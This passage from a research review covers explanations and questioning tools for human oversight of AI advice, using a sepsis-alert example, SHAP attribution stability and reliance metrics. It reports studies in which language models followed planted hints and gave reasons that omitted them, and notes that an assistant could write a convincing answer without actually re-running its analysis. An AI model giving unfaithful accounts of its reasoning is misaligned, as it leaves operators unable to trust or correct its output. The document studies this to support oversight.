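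In conversational explanation, the nurse asks the questions. She might type "How old is the lactate result?" and get the time of the sample. This works well for checking doubts she already has, but it won't raise new ones. To answer some questions, such as whether there would have been an alert without the lactate result, the assistant needs to run the program again without it. A language model can skip this step and still write a convincing answer, and she would have no easy way to tell.

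An AI critic is a second model that reviews the first one's output and lists possible faults. Given the time of each sample, it could report the stale lactate reading even if the nurse had no doubts. It has no way to detect the drug, although it might suggest asking about medicines in general. False objections are a danger, because a critic that finds fault with every alert would make the nurse reject good advice along with bad, as the alarming tool did in the earlier table.

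In two-sided debate, one AI argues that the patient has sepsis, another argues that she doesn't, and the nurse judges between them. Each side is meant to expose the weaknesses in the other's case, so that a person can judge arguments they could not have produced. The side arguing against sepsis would have good reason to bring up the age of the lactate sample. Neither side could mention the drug, because it isn't in the record they would both be working from. If the alert had been right, one AI would still have argued against it as persuasively as it could.

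### Faithfulness

Many of these tools depend on an explanation of how the AI reached its output. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the output, plausible if it makes sense to people, and useful if it helps them do their task. For example, an explanation that attributes a sepsis alert to raised lactate is plausible even if the AI didn't use lactate, but in that case it isn't faithful.

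*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides faithfulness into four requirements. Each step must matter, so that reversing it could change the answer. The answer must depend on the stated reasoning. The explanation must include every important cause. The reasoning must also be sound. This last requirement is odd, as Barez and colleagues partly concede, because a faithful account of bad reasoning will be unsound.

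A faithful explanation accurately describes how the model reached its output, but the model may have used wrong or outdated information about the patient. A perfectly faithful attribution would still give the stale lactate reading 0.30, because the reading contributed that much. A link to the laboratory report can help the nurse check a fact about the patient even if the assistant's written reasons had nothing to do with how it reached its answer. An unfaithful explanation does the most damage when the operator uses it to decide what to check. If the program had relied on something other than the lactate, checking the lactate would waste the nurse's time and might falsely reassure her.

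### Testing feature attributions

Attributions are approximations. Three inputs have eight combinations, but 30 have more than a billion, so SHAP software usually tries only a sample. Most models also can't run with an input missing, so the software fills the gap with values from other patients and averages the results. The choice of patients therefore affects the attributions.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran SHAP several times on the same model and the same case. In one example, a model refused someone a loan. The first explanation gave the amount of credit, existing credit lines and the length of the loan as the top three reasons. The second gave savings, the current account and credit history. The top-ranked inputs could change even when the model was highly confident in its prediction, so a high confidence score doesn't mean the explanation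 is stable.

Hwang and colleagues used 100 records to fill the gaps, as SHAP's own tutorials do, but earlier research they cite found more stable results with 1,000. Using more records takes more computing time, and they needed about 24 hours on a specialised processor to explain 9,000 cases once.

Inputs that tend to rise and fall together cause a deeper problem. Suppose the program also used blood acidity, which often rises with lactate. One version of the program might rely mostly on lactate and another mostly on acidity, with equally good predictions. A faithful ranking would put lactate first for one version and acidity first for the other, so a ranking that stayed the same would be wrong about one of them unless it ranked the two inputs equally. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that, with such inputs, no ranking can be faithful, stable when developers retrain the model,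 and complete in the sense of ranking every input. It found unstable rankings in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets. The main reason the nurse sees for an alert could therefore change after a routine software update, even if the patients had not changed.

SHAP can give credit to an input that the model ignores, as *The Explanation Game* (2019) showed with a simple model. This can happen if the ignored input tends to accompany one that the model uses.

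The usual test of an attribution is to remove the inputs it ranks highest and measure how far the output falls. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes this test and the reverse, which keeps only the top inputs and measures how much of the output remains. In the sepsis example, removing lactate lowers the risk from 0.82 to 0.46, and keeping only lactate gives 0.44. Checking that the contributions add up to the output is a much weaker test, because any three numbers that total 0.62 would pass, even if they assigned most of the total to age.

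SHAP does much better than chance on tests like these, but its performance varies by dataset. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) scored how well attributions ranked inputs by their real effect on a model, with random attributions scoring about zero. SHAP averaged about 0.62 on Californian housing data, but scored between 0.20 and 0.35 on a wine dataset with eleven related chemical measurements. Clinical measurements are often related too, so the wine result may be the better guide to how SHAP would perform in a hospital.

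### Testing a language model's reasons

Researchers often test a model's written reasons by planting a hint. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a line suggesting an answer. If the model switches to the suggested answer, the hint presumably caused the change, and a faithful explanation would mention it. Barez and colleagues describe a 2025 test of this kind in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent.

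A hospital record can also contain hints. Suppose a doctor had typed "query sepsis" in the woman's notes the night before. An assistant might adopt that suggestion and justify it with the lactate and the breathing rate, without mentioning the note. The nurse would then think that two separate judgements agreed, when the assistant had only repeated the doctor's.

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave 100 medical exam questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which newer models have since replaced. Without hints, the models answered 86 to 92 per cent of the questions correctly. When a hint pointed to a wrong answer, they chose that answer in 74 to 85 per cent of cases. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations. Claude mentioned it in 51 per cent of cases but followed it about as often as the others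 did. The hint stated outright that a particular option was correct, so the models may have been obeying what looked like an instruction. That makes the wrong answers less surprising, but the explanations should still have mentioned the hint.

Operators often see only a model's final answer and not its working, which can make the answer harder to question. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, examined 10,506 cases in which 12 models with downloadable weights had followed a misleading hint. In 55.4 per cent of them, words related to the hint appeared in the working but not in the visible answer. The figure ranged from about 20 per cent to 95 per cent, depending on the model. The true gap may be smaller, because Young searched for keywords, some as common as "source" and "pattern", and working that runs to thousands of words is likely to contain a few of those by chance.

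The numbers also depend heavily on method. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 74.8 per cent of the time, nearly double the figure in the 2025 test. The paper attributes the difference to more obvious hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. Even so, in both tests the model often failed to mention a hint that had affected its answer.

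Another kind of test removes the reasons a model gives and checks whether its answer changes. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, asked six mostly small models to answer 150 medical questions and name the clinical concepts behind each answer. They then deleted those concepts from the question one at a time, and only 23.3 per cent of the deletions changed the answer. In a similar test on individual reasoning steps, Afolabi and colleagues found that about 10 per cent of deletions changed the answer.

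These figures probably make the explanations look less faithful than they are. In the sepsis example, the risk is 0.54 without the breathing rate and 0.72 without age, so the alert would still go out in either case. Only removing lactate stops it. This test would therefore count only lactate as a real reason, even though all three inputs raised the risk. Afolabi and colleagues accept that removing one step at a time gives a lower bound. Bolla and colleagues found that the concepts mattered less often for correct answers (21 per cent) than for incorrect ones (40 per cent), which they call a paradox. They suspect that the models were using shortcuts, but the limitation of removing one item at a time may also explain the result. An easy case often has several signs of the same disease, and a good doctor could also lose one of them and still reach the right diagnosis.

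Some evidence supports the use of written reasoning. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length mentioned the cues that had influenced their answers much more often than other models did. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research suggesting that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to get the answer. A long drug-dose calculation may therefore be more informative than three sentences about sepsis, which a model could easily write after reaching its answer.

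Many developers rely on written reasoning anyway. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers involving chains of thought, and about a fifth treated the written steps as an account of how a model really works. Of the 35 papers on medical AI, 40 per cent did.

Another approach is to read the model's internal activity. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) judged explanations by whether they help predict what a model will do when someone edits its input. In one case, a model misdescribed the range of numbers that a piece of code could produce in 26 of 30 attempts. When the labels "max" and "min" in the code were changed to "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30 attempts, so the original labels had apparently caused it. The researchers then gave an AI predictor the model's transcripts, along with three tools for reading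 the model's internal activity. The predictor did no better with any of the tools than with the transcripts alone.

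## Theory: when a tool can expose an error

Even a faithful explanation may leave the operator's decision unchanged. For a questioning tool to prevent an error, the operator has to look at what it shows, understand it, notice that it conflicts with something they know, override the AI's advice, and decide correctly.

### Where the steps fail

In the earlier example of the false sepsis alert with a fourteen-hour-old lactate reading, the nurse may never look at the explanation because she is busy or already agrees with the alert. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites research in which agreeing with an AI's conclusion reduced people's scrutiny of its reasoning. This is a problem because operators are least likely to catch the AI's error without help when they have made the same error themselves.

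If she does look, she may misread the explanation, for example by subtracting lactate's bar from the total. Or she may read it correctly and see nothing odd, because high lactate is a good reason to suspect sepsis. To notice a conflict, she needs a fact that doesn't fit, such as the time of the sample or the drug the patient took at home.

She may also notice the problem and still follow the alert because the protocol requires it. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) therefore defines effective oversight as reliable error detection plus effective intervention. Correcting an error is harder when there are more options. Rejecting a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question gives the right one, but a doctor who rejects one of seven possible diagnoses still has to choose among the other six.

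Suppose each of the five steps succeeds 80 per cent of the time once the previous one has succeeded. The tool then prevents about 33 per cent of the errors (0.8⁵). Making the explanation clear enough for every operator to understand would raise the figure only to 41 per cent.

### Is checking worth the effort?

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that overreliance is often a strategic choice, not an inevitable product of human psychology. In their cost-benefit model, an operator can do the task alone, check the AI's answer, or accept it without checking. Operators weigh the effort of each option against its expected benefit, often unconsciously, and choose the one that seems best.

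They describe the model in words, but a simple version in symbols is that an operator checks when

p × q × B > C

Here p is the operator's estimate of the chance that the advice is wrong, q is the chance that checking would reveal the error, B is the benefit to the operator of correcting it, and C is the time or effort that checking takes. Suppose an operator thinks one recommendation in ten is wrong, expects a check to catch half of the errors, and values a correction as much as an hour of work. A check is then worth up to three minutes (0.1 × 0.5 × 60). If it takes five, accepting the advice unchecked is reasonable for the operator, though it may not be in the patient's interest.

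The model predicts that explanations will reduce overreliance most on hard tasks, where checking an explanation saves the most work over solving the problem alone. It also predicts less overreliance when explanations are easier to use and when the reward for a correct answer is higher. Many explanations may fail to reduce overreliance because checking them saves little work. In one earlier experiment that Vasconcelos and colleagues discuss, people judged the nutritional content of a meal from a photograph, and the AI explained its answer by listing the ingredients. Checking the list took about as much effort as judging the meal from scratch.

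Their maze experiments largely supported the model, but the mazes suited it well. Whenever the AI was wrong, its explanation showed a path going through a wall, so a careful check would always reveal the error. They also designed the task to minimise the effects of trust. In a hospital, an explanation might make the system look competent and so lower p. The nurse would then see less reason to check, even though checking would take less effort.

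Cognitive forcing can reduce the work an operator saves by accepting the AI's answer unchecked. A nurse who has to enter her own estimate first, for example, has already done much of the work by the time she sees the AI's answer.

### Is checking possible?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld) argues that explanations improve people's decisions only to the extent that they make the AI's answer easier to verify. Most explanations describe how the AI reached its answer, which does not show that the answer is right.

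Their main example is also a maze. Suppose the AI says that a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, a person has to solve the maze or trust the AI. If the AI draws the path, the person can check in seconds whether it crosses a wall. Many problems in computer science are like this, with solutions that are hard to find but easy to check.

Even here, the check can confirm the AI's answer but can't refute it. If the path crosses a wall, the explanation is wrong, but the answer could still be right because another path might work. A small change to the question can also make the same explanation insufficient. If the AI has to say which of three exits is closest, a path to its chosen exit doesn't show that the other two are farther away. Fok and Weld predict that people would need to see the shortest path to each exit.

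The same applies to highlighted text. If someone asks where Albert Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a trusted source that gives his birthplace as Ulm is enough to answer the question. But if they ask whether a film review is positive, highlighted praise for the special effects isn't enough, because the reviewer might go on to call the film terrible.

Feature attributions rarely allow this kind of check. At best they expose an obvious flaw, such as the pneumonia detector's reliance on hospital marks. Fok and Weld give two reasons why this seldom helps. The AI can be wrong for a plausible reason, as it was about the lactate, so the explanation raises no suspicion. It can also be right for a bad reason, and an operator who spots the flaw may then reject a correct answer. Even an operator who avoids that mistake has to solve the problem from scratch, so the explanation saves no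 time.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that an explanation calculated from the case and the AI's recommendation gives a perfectly rational operator no new information, because the operator already has both. Real operators can still benefit because the explanation saves them effort. A tool that retrieves something they haven't seen, such as the time of a blood sample, can also give them new information.

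Fok and Weld connect their argument to older research on groups. Psychologists found that a group member who has the right answer can demonstrate it to the others under four conditions:

- the group shares a system of concepts, such as arithmetic
- there is enough information to solve the problem
- members who can't solve it can still recognise a correct solution
- the member who has solved it has the ability, motivation and time to explain

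The sepsis case fails the second condition because nobody recorded the drug. Predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, also fail it because the outcome depends partly on things that haven't happened yet, which no explanation can supply.

As evidence, Fok and Weld classified 29 tasks from earlier studies. In the five where the explanation let people verify the answer, people and the AI together did better than either did alone, a result called complementary performance. This happened in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three it also happened when people saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence.

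This pattern fits the theory well, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known, and there were only five successes. Complementary performance is also much harder to achieve than a reduction in overreliance. A tool could halve the number of wrong answers people accept and still leave them less accurate than the AI alone, so the 21 failures don't show that those explanations had no effect on overreliance.

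### General doubt and better discrimination

Suppose an AI answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 900 right. An operator reviews every answer, first without a tool and then with one of two hypothetical tools.

| | No tool | Tool X | Tool Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong answers accepted (of 100)** | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| **Right answers rejected (of 900)** | 45 | 90 | 45 |
| **Correct decisions (of 1,000)** | 895 | 870 | 915 |

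Tool X and Tool Y both reduce overreliance by a third, from 60 cases to 40. But with Tool X, the operator also rejects twice as many right answers, and so makes 25 fewer correct decisions than with no tool. With Tool Y, the operator rejects the same number of right answers as with no tool, and so makes 20 more correct decisions.

The AI alone scores 900. Each wrong answer the operator rejects adds one point, and each right answer they reject subtracts one. Adding an operator therefore raises the score only if more than half of their rejections are justified. The operator is justified in 60 of 150 rejections with Tool X and 60 of 105 with Tool Y. Tool Y is the only case in which adding an operator raises the score.

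Tool X might still be worth using. Compared with no tool, it leads operators to accept 20 fewer wrong answers but reject 45 more right ones. It therefore reduces total harm if accepting a wrong answer is more than 2.25 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. A missed cancer, for example, could easily be that much more harmful than an unnecessary second scan.

### Counting decisions

Accuracy, the share of final decisions that are correct, is the most common measure, used in 16 of the 22 studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) defines appropriate reliance so that it equals accuracy. But accuracy can rise just because people accept more advice, as it did with the reassuring tool in the earlier table. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. Yet participants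 overrode wrong advice 37.7 per cent of the time with explanations and 40.0 per cent without, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper warns against reading the gains as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

Some studies report how often people agree with the AI or switch to its answer, but neither number shows whether they were right to do so. Judging that requires the rates of both overreliance and underreliance. In Raees and Papangelis's review, 13 studies measured overreliance but only eight measured underreliance.

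Signal detection theory, which describes how people distinguish a signal from noise, combines the two rates into a measure of discrimination and a measure of general doubt. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the formulas for people checking AI work:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

H is the share of wrong answers the operator rejects, and F is the share of right answers they reject. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.95) is about 1.64. Sensitivity, d′, is higher when the operator is better at telling wrong answers from right ones. The criterion, c, is higher when the operator needs more evidence before rejecting an answer.

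| | No tool | Tool X | Tool Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agreement with the AI** | 91.5% | 85.0% | 89.5% |
| **Sensitivity (d′)** | 1.39 | 1.53 | 1.90 |
| **Criterion (c)** | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.70 |

Tool X slightly improves discrimination, but it mainly makes the operator much more willing to reject answers, which lowers accuracy by more than the better discrimination raises it. Someone who looked only at accuracy would wrongly conclude that Tool X made the operator worse at spotting errors. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that researchers who measure only accuracy and agreement miss this kind of shift in how much evidence people require.

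The formulas assume that the operator's impressions of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, which may not be true. They also require a reasonable number of errors. If an experiment contains only four wrong answers and a participant catches all of them, H is 1 and d′ is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of errors, which makes H 0.9, but an estimate based on so few errors is still very rough.

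Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, propose a score from 0 to 1 that places an operator's accuracy between the worst and best possible for someone who accepts the same share of the advice. With Tool X, the possible range is 750 to 950 correct decisions, and 870 gives a score of 0.60. With Tool Y, the range is 795 to 995, and 915 also gives 0.60. Readers therefore can't distinguish the tools from the score alone, but they can if researchers also report the acceptance rate, as Schoeffer and colleagues do.

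### Measures that use a first answer

None of these measures shows what the operator would have decided without the AI. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, solve this by having people answer both before and after seeing the advice. Suppose the operator with no tool does this and gets 800 of 1,000 first answers right.

| First answer and advice | Cases | Final decision |
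|---|---|---|
| **Both right** | 750 | Keeps the answer every time |
| **Operator wrong, AI right** | 150 | Switches to the AI's answer 105 times |
| **Operator right, AI wrong** | 50 | Keeps own answer 40 times |
| **Both wrong** | 50 | Keeps the answer every time |

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in the second row where the operator switches, here 105 of 150, or 70 per cent. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share in the third row where the operator doesn't switch, here 40 of 50, or 80 per cent. An ideal operator would score 100 per cent on both. Researchers need both numbers because a tool can raise one while lowering the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to higher RAIR than feature-based explanations did, but lower RSR than no explanation.

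Both measures ignore cases where the first answer and the advice agree. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the usual reason, that nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or just shared its opinion. Excluding these cases is sensible, but it leaves out most of the overreliance in the example. The operator accepts 60 wrong answers, 50 of which match their own first answer. If a tool led them to correct ten of those 50, neither RAIR nor RSR would change. Raees and Papangelis found two studies that use a less common approach, which does classify cases where the first answer and the advice agree.

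Asking people for a first answer before showing them the AI's advice is also a form of cognitive forcing. Twenty of the 22 studies in the review did this in some form, so their participants may have thought harder than operators who see the advice straight away. Schoeffer and colleagues add that people may stick to a first answer because they have already committed to it.

Guo and colleagues also use first answers, but they measure how much accuracy or other payoff the operator loses, and why. They consider only disagreements and compare the operator with a perfectly rational one who chooses between the two answers. In the example, there are 200 disagreements, and the AI is right in 150 of them. If we assume for simplicity that the rational operator can always tell who is right, they would side with the AI in 75 per cent of disagreements and make 950 correct decisions overall, 50 more than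 the AI alone.

The actual operator sides with the AI in 115 of the 200 disagreements, or 57.5 per cent. This is underreliance by Guo and colleagues' definition, even though the operator accepts 60 per cent of the AI's wrong answers. They reject the usual definition of appropriate reliance partly because of such contradictions. An operator who scores 895 when the AI alone scores 900 would have done better by always accepting its advice, yet is seriously overreliant by the usual measure.

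Guo and colleagues then split the operator's loss in two. Someone who sided with the AI 115 times, always in the right cases, would make 915 correct decisions. The gap between 950 and 915 is reliance loss, which comes from siding with the AI too rarely or too often. The gap between 915 and the actual 895 is discrimination loss, which comes from siding with it in the wrong cases. They divide each gap by the 50 correct decisions that a rational operator could add to the AI's score, giving 0.7 and 0.4. The total exceeds 1 because this operator does worse than the AI alone.

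The division can change how we interpret an experiment. Bansal and colleagues had people answer law school admission questions with an AI's help, and suggested that explanations had failed to help because they made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the study and confirmed the overreliance, but found that it lowered people's performance very little. Most of the loss came from misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept, which a general warning to trust the AI less would not fix.

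The method requires estimating what a rational operator could achieve, which is difficult when every case is different. It also allows only two choices, the operator's first answer or the AI's. Discrimination loss doesn't show which step failed, because an operator who never opened the explanation and one who misread it could have the same loss.

### When the AI is usually right

Fok and Weld imagine a person who is right 60 per cent of the time and an AI that is right 99.999 per cent of the time. If the person is unsure and accepts a wrong answer from the AI, this counts as overreliance under the usual definition. Fok and Weld think this is unfair, because accepting the answer was the best decision the person could have made. They prefer to call reliance appropriate when operators follow either their own judgement or the AI's, whichever is more likely to be right given what they know at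 the time. This is a more reasonable standard for judging operators, but an operator could meet it by always deferring to a very good AI, and would then never catch an error.

Operators also need stronger evidence to override a more accurate AI. In the example, the AI gives nine right answers for every wrong one. If accepting a wrong answer is as harmful as rejecting a right one, the operator should reject an answer only when the evidence against it is more than nine times as likely to appear with a wrong answer as with a right one. If the AI were right 99 per cent of the time, the threshold would be 99 times. One odd detail in a patient's record will rarely be such strong evidence.

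With no tool, the operator in the example rejects 85 answers. According to signal detection theory, an operator with the same sensitivity would make the most correct decisions, about 909, by rejecting only 29 answers, 19 of them wrong and 10 right. Accuracy would improve, but overreliance would get worse, because the operator would accept 81 of the AI's 100 wrong answers instead of 60. In the model in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a general tendency to accept advice also improves performance when the AI is more accurate than the person. The best policy changes if one kind of error is more harmful than the other. If accepting a wrong answer were nine times as harmful as rejecting a right one, the operator should reject any answer that the evidence counts against even slightly.

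Schoeffer and colleagues prove a stricter limit for yes-or-no decisions. If an AI is right 90 per cent of the time, an operator who accepts less than 80 per cent of its advice will be less accurate than the AI, however well they choose what to reject. An operator who can't tell right advice from wrong becomes less accurate, on average, with each rejection. Schemmer and colleagues note that if the errors are random and have no pattern that people can detect, people should always follow an AI that is better than they are, and no questioning tool can help.

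Checking is also less worthwhile when errors are rare. In the earlier calculation, a check was worth up to three minutes when the operator thought one recommendation in ten was wrong. At one in a hundred, it is worth up to 18 seconds. An operator who checked and caught all ten errors in 1,000 cases would be no more accurate than the AI if they also rejected ten of the 990 right answers.

This affects how to read experiments, because researchers often include extra errors to get enough data. Schemmer and colleagues used an AI that was 86 per cent accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, but selected reviews so that its advice was right half the time. Suppose researchers tested Tools X and Y on 500 right answers and 500 wrong ones, and operators rejected the same share of each as before. Operators would make 675 correct decisions with no tool, 750 with Tool X and 775 with Tool Y. Tool X would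 look like a clear success, even though it makes operators less accurate when the AI is right 90 per cent of the time.

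## Online experiments with explanations and prompts

Much of the evidence on questioning tools comes from short experiments on crowdsourcing sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, which pay people to do small tasks online. Participants make a series of decisions with advice from an AI, which is often simulated. Some see only the advice, while others also see an explanation or a prompt. Researchers randomly assign participants to these groups, so if one group accepts much less wrong advice than another, the tool is the likely cause. The researchers also know every correct answer and can decide in advance when the advice will be wrong, which they could not do with real patients.

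Few participants are experts, so researchers choose tasks that most adults can attempt, such as judging a review or solving a maze.

### Explaining wrong answers

By 2020 several studies had found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that the AI in these studies had been more accurate than the participants, so anything that made people accept more advice would have improved their results. Letting the AI decide alone would have improved them further. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI and an average person were about equally accurate, and recruited 1,626 people to answer them.

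In two of the tasks, participants decided whether a beer or book review was mostly positive or negative. Each participant judged 50 reviews, and the AI judged 84 per cent of them correctly. The third task used 20 multiple-choice questions from the law school admission test, and the AI got 65 per cent of these right. A comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence in that answer. Other groups, of about 100 people each, also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI. For the law questions, the explanation was a short argument for the AI's answer, which the researchers wrote themselves.

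Explanations made no significant difference to accuracy on any task. On the beer reviews, participants were right 89 per cent of the time when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88 per cent of the time when they also saw highlighted words supporting that answer. Both groups did better than the AI alone or people alone (82 per cent), so this complementary performance was not due to the explanations.

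The averages hid two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and law questions, explaining the AI's answer made participants more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as would happen if explanations merely reassured people. The pattern reversed on the book reviews, where participants with explanations did 5 per cent better when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest this was because people found most of those reviews easy. Participants learned after each review whether they had been right, so they may have seen the AI fail on obvious cases and begun to ignore it.

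They also tried an explanation that encouraged doubt only when the AI was unsure. If its confidence fell below a threshold, the screen highlighted evidence for both answers instead of one. In each set of 50 reviews, 25 fell below the threshold, including seven of the eight that the AI got wrong. Participants agreed with the AI less often on those reviews, but they were no more accurate than the comparison group. The AI was right about the other 18 of these 25 reviews, and participants still had to work out which answers to reject.

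People still liked these explanations. When the researchers wrote the highlights, 70 per cent of participants judging beer reviews found the AI's help useful, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only its confidence. On the law questions, the figures were 63 and 45 per cent. A company that chose a questioning tool by surveying its users would have picked one that did not improve their accuracy.

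### A transparent model

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) ran four experiments in which a total of 3,800 participants estimated the selling prices of apartments, mostly with help from a simple model. The model multiplied facts such as the floor area and the number of bathrooms by fixed amounts, then added up the results. Some participants could see these amounts, while others got the same predictions from a "black box" that hid them.

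The model added $350,000 for each bathroom. This was reasonable for ordinary New York apartments, but the last apartment in the test had one bedroom and three bathrooms in only 726 square feet, and the model priced it far too high. People who saw the transparent model could in principle see why, because the bathrooms alone added more than $1 million. Yet in the first experiment, they stayed closer to the inflated price than people who saw the black box. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

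People who saw a transparent version of the model with only two inputs could guess its predictions to within $132,000 on average, while the other groups were off by $206,000 to $261,000. This better understanding of the model didn't help the first group notice when a prediction was obviously wrong.

In the third experiment, participants priced each apartment themselves before they saw the model, and the transparent version no longer did any harm. In the fourth, it did harm again unless a message pointed out that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers had overwhelmed people and distracted them from the apartment. If so, a simple prompt can prevent the harm that an explanation does. However, the system can only provide this warning if it can detect that a case is unusual.

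This evidence comes from price estimates for two unusual apartments. The researchers invented the one with three bathrooms, so it had no real price to compare with the estimates. The other was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People without a model estimated its price more accurately than people with one, and people with a transparent model made larger errors than people with a black-box model.

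The experiments do resemble an operator's work in one important way. Participants always saw eight facts about each apartment, even when the model used only two, so they could know something relevant that the model didn't take into account. Decision researchers call this the "broken leg problem". A model may predict very well how often people go to the cinema, but anyone who knows that a particular person is in a full-length cast should ignore its prediction for that person. Hart was in the same position when he noticed the catheter.

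### When explanations made checking cheaper

Vasconcelos and colleagues designed their 2023 maze experiments to find conditions in which explanations do reduce overreliance. Across five studies, 731 people had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. In the main studies the AI was right 80 per cent of the time, and its explanation was a highlighted path to the exit it had chosen. The mazes measured 10, 25 or 50 squares on each side.

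| Change | Maze size | Effect on overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| **Highlighted path added to the answer** | Small or medium | No clear difference |
| **Highlighted path added to the answer** | Large | Lower |
| **Written directions added to the answer** | Any | No clear difference |
| **Path turns blue after crossing a wall** | Large | Fell to zero |
| **Bonus of 50 cents for a correct answer, up from one cent** | Large | Lower |

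The written directions ("left, up, right") described the same kind of path as the highlighting, but following them through the maze took so much effort that people did no better than with the answer alone. Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected the highlighted path to help on medium mazes too, but it didn't. The finding of zero overreliance comes from only 15 people, so it shows that an obvious enough explanation can nearly eliminate overreliance on this task but may not always do so.

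In the last study, participants could earn 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's answer, or fewer if they also got an explanation. They gave up more credits for explanations that saved them more work, about 17 more on medium mazes than on small ones and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

The studies did not measure underreliance, but accuracy on the large mazes also rose. The AI gave the right answer four times out of five, so accuracy would probably have fallen if participants had become suspicious of all its answers.

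Defenders of explanations could use these results to answer the earlier experiments. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that the review task was too easy for an explanation to save much work, and that the arguments for the law questions were too complicated. If Fok and Weld are right about verification, the early experiments tested people on checks that nobody could have carried out.

The reply is convincing about highlighted words but less so about the apartments, where participants still did worse even though the transparent model showed them exactly where the inflated price came from. It is also a little too flexible, because it allows an explanation's failure to be put down to either a task that was too easy or an explanation that was too hard, and both judgements were made after the results. Even if the reply is right, it gives little support to feature attributions such as SHAP, which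 rarely let operators check an answer.

### Similar cases

Two experiments on explanations that show similar past cases led to opposite conclusions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, 274 people identified birds in 12 photographs. They gave an answer, saw the AI's suggestion, and could then change their answer. The AI was right about seven of the 12. Some participants also saw which parts of the photograph had influenced the AI, or two similar photographs from its training data, or both.

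| Explanation | Corrected a wrong answer after right advice | Kept a right answer after wrong advice | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 41.1% | 88.8% | 66.9% |
| **Influential parts of the photograph** | 33.1% | 83.7% | 65.5% |
| **Similar photographs** | 49.0% | 79.3% | 65.4% |
| **Both** | 50.4% | 72.7% | 63.4% |

The groups that saw similar photographs followed the AI's advice more often, whether it was right or wrong, and were no more accurate than people who saw no explanation. In a second task, similar photographs seemed to help people predict the AI's answers for new birds. As in the apartment experiment, understanding the model better didn't help people catch its errors.

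Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, found that explanations showing similar cases reduced overreliance and led to complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together do better than either alone. Their 26 participants estimated people's incomes and classified short biographies while thinking aloud. Explanations that highlighted influential features increased overreliance, as they had in several earlier studies.

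The results most likely differ because the examples came with different information. Chen and colleagues showed the AI's prediction and the correct answer for each similar case, so participants could see if the AI had recently been wrong about someone similar to the person they were judging. The bird experiment left out the labels to keep the amount of information equal across conditions. Two unlabelled photographs of similar birds mainly show that the AI has found a good match, which is reassuring even when the AI has named the wrong species.

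The studies differ in other ways too. Nearly three-quarters of Chen and colleagues' participants had often used machine-learning tools or considered themselves experts in them. They also talked through each decision, which may have made them think harder than they otherwise would have. But the idea that examples help when they reveal the AI's past errors would be easy to test, and many systems already hold the necessary records.

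### Cognitive forcing

Cognitive forcing came to AI from medicine and aviation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) lists examples from those fields, including checklists, diagnostic "time-outs" and rules that make a doctor consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. The best-known test with AI advice is *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). It used the meal photographs that Vasconcelos and colleagues later cited as an example of a task where checking saves little work.

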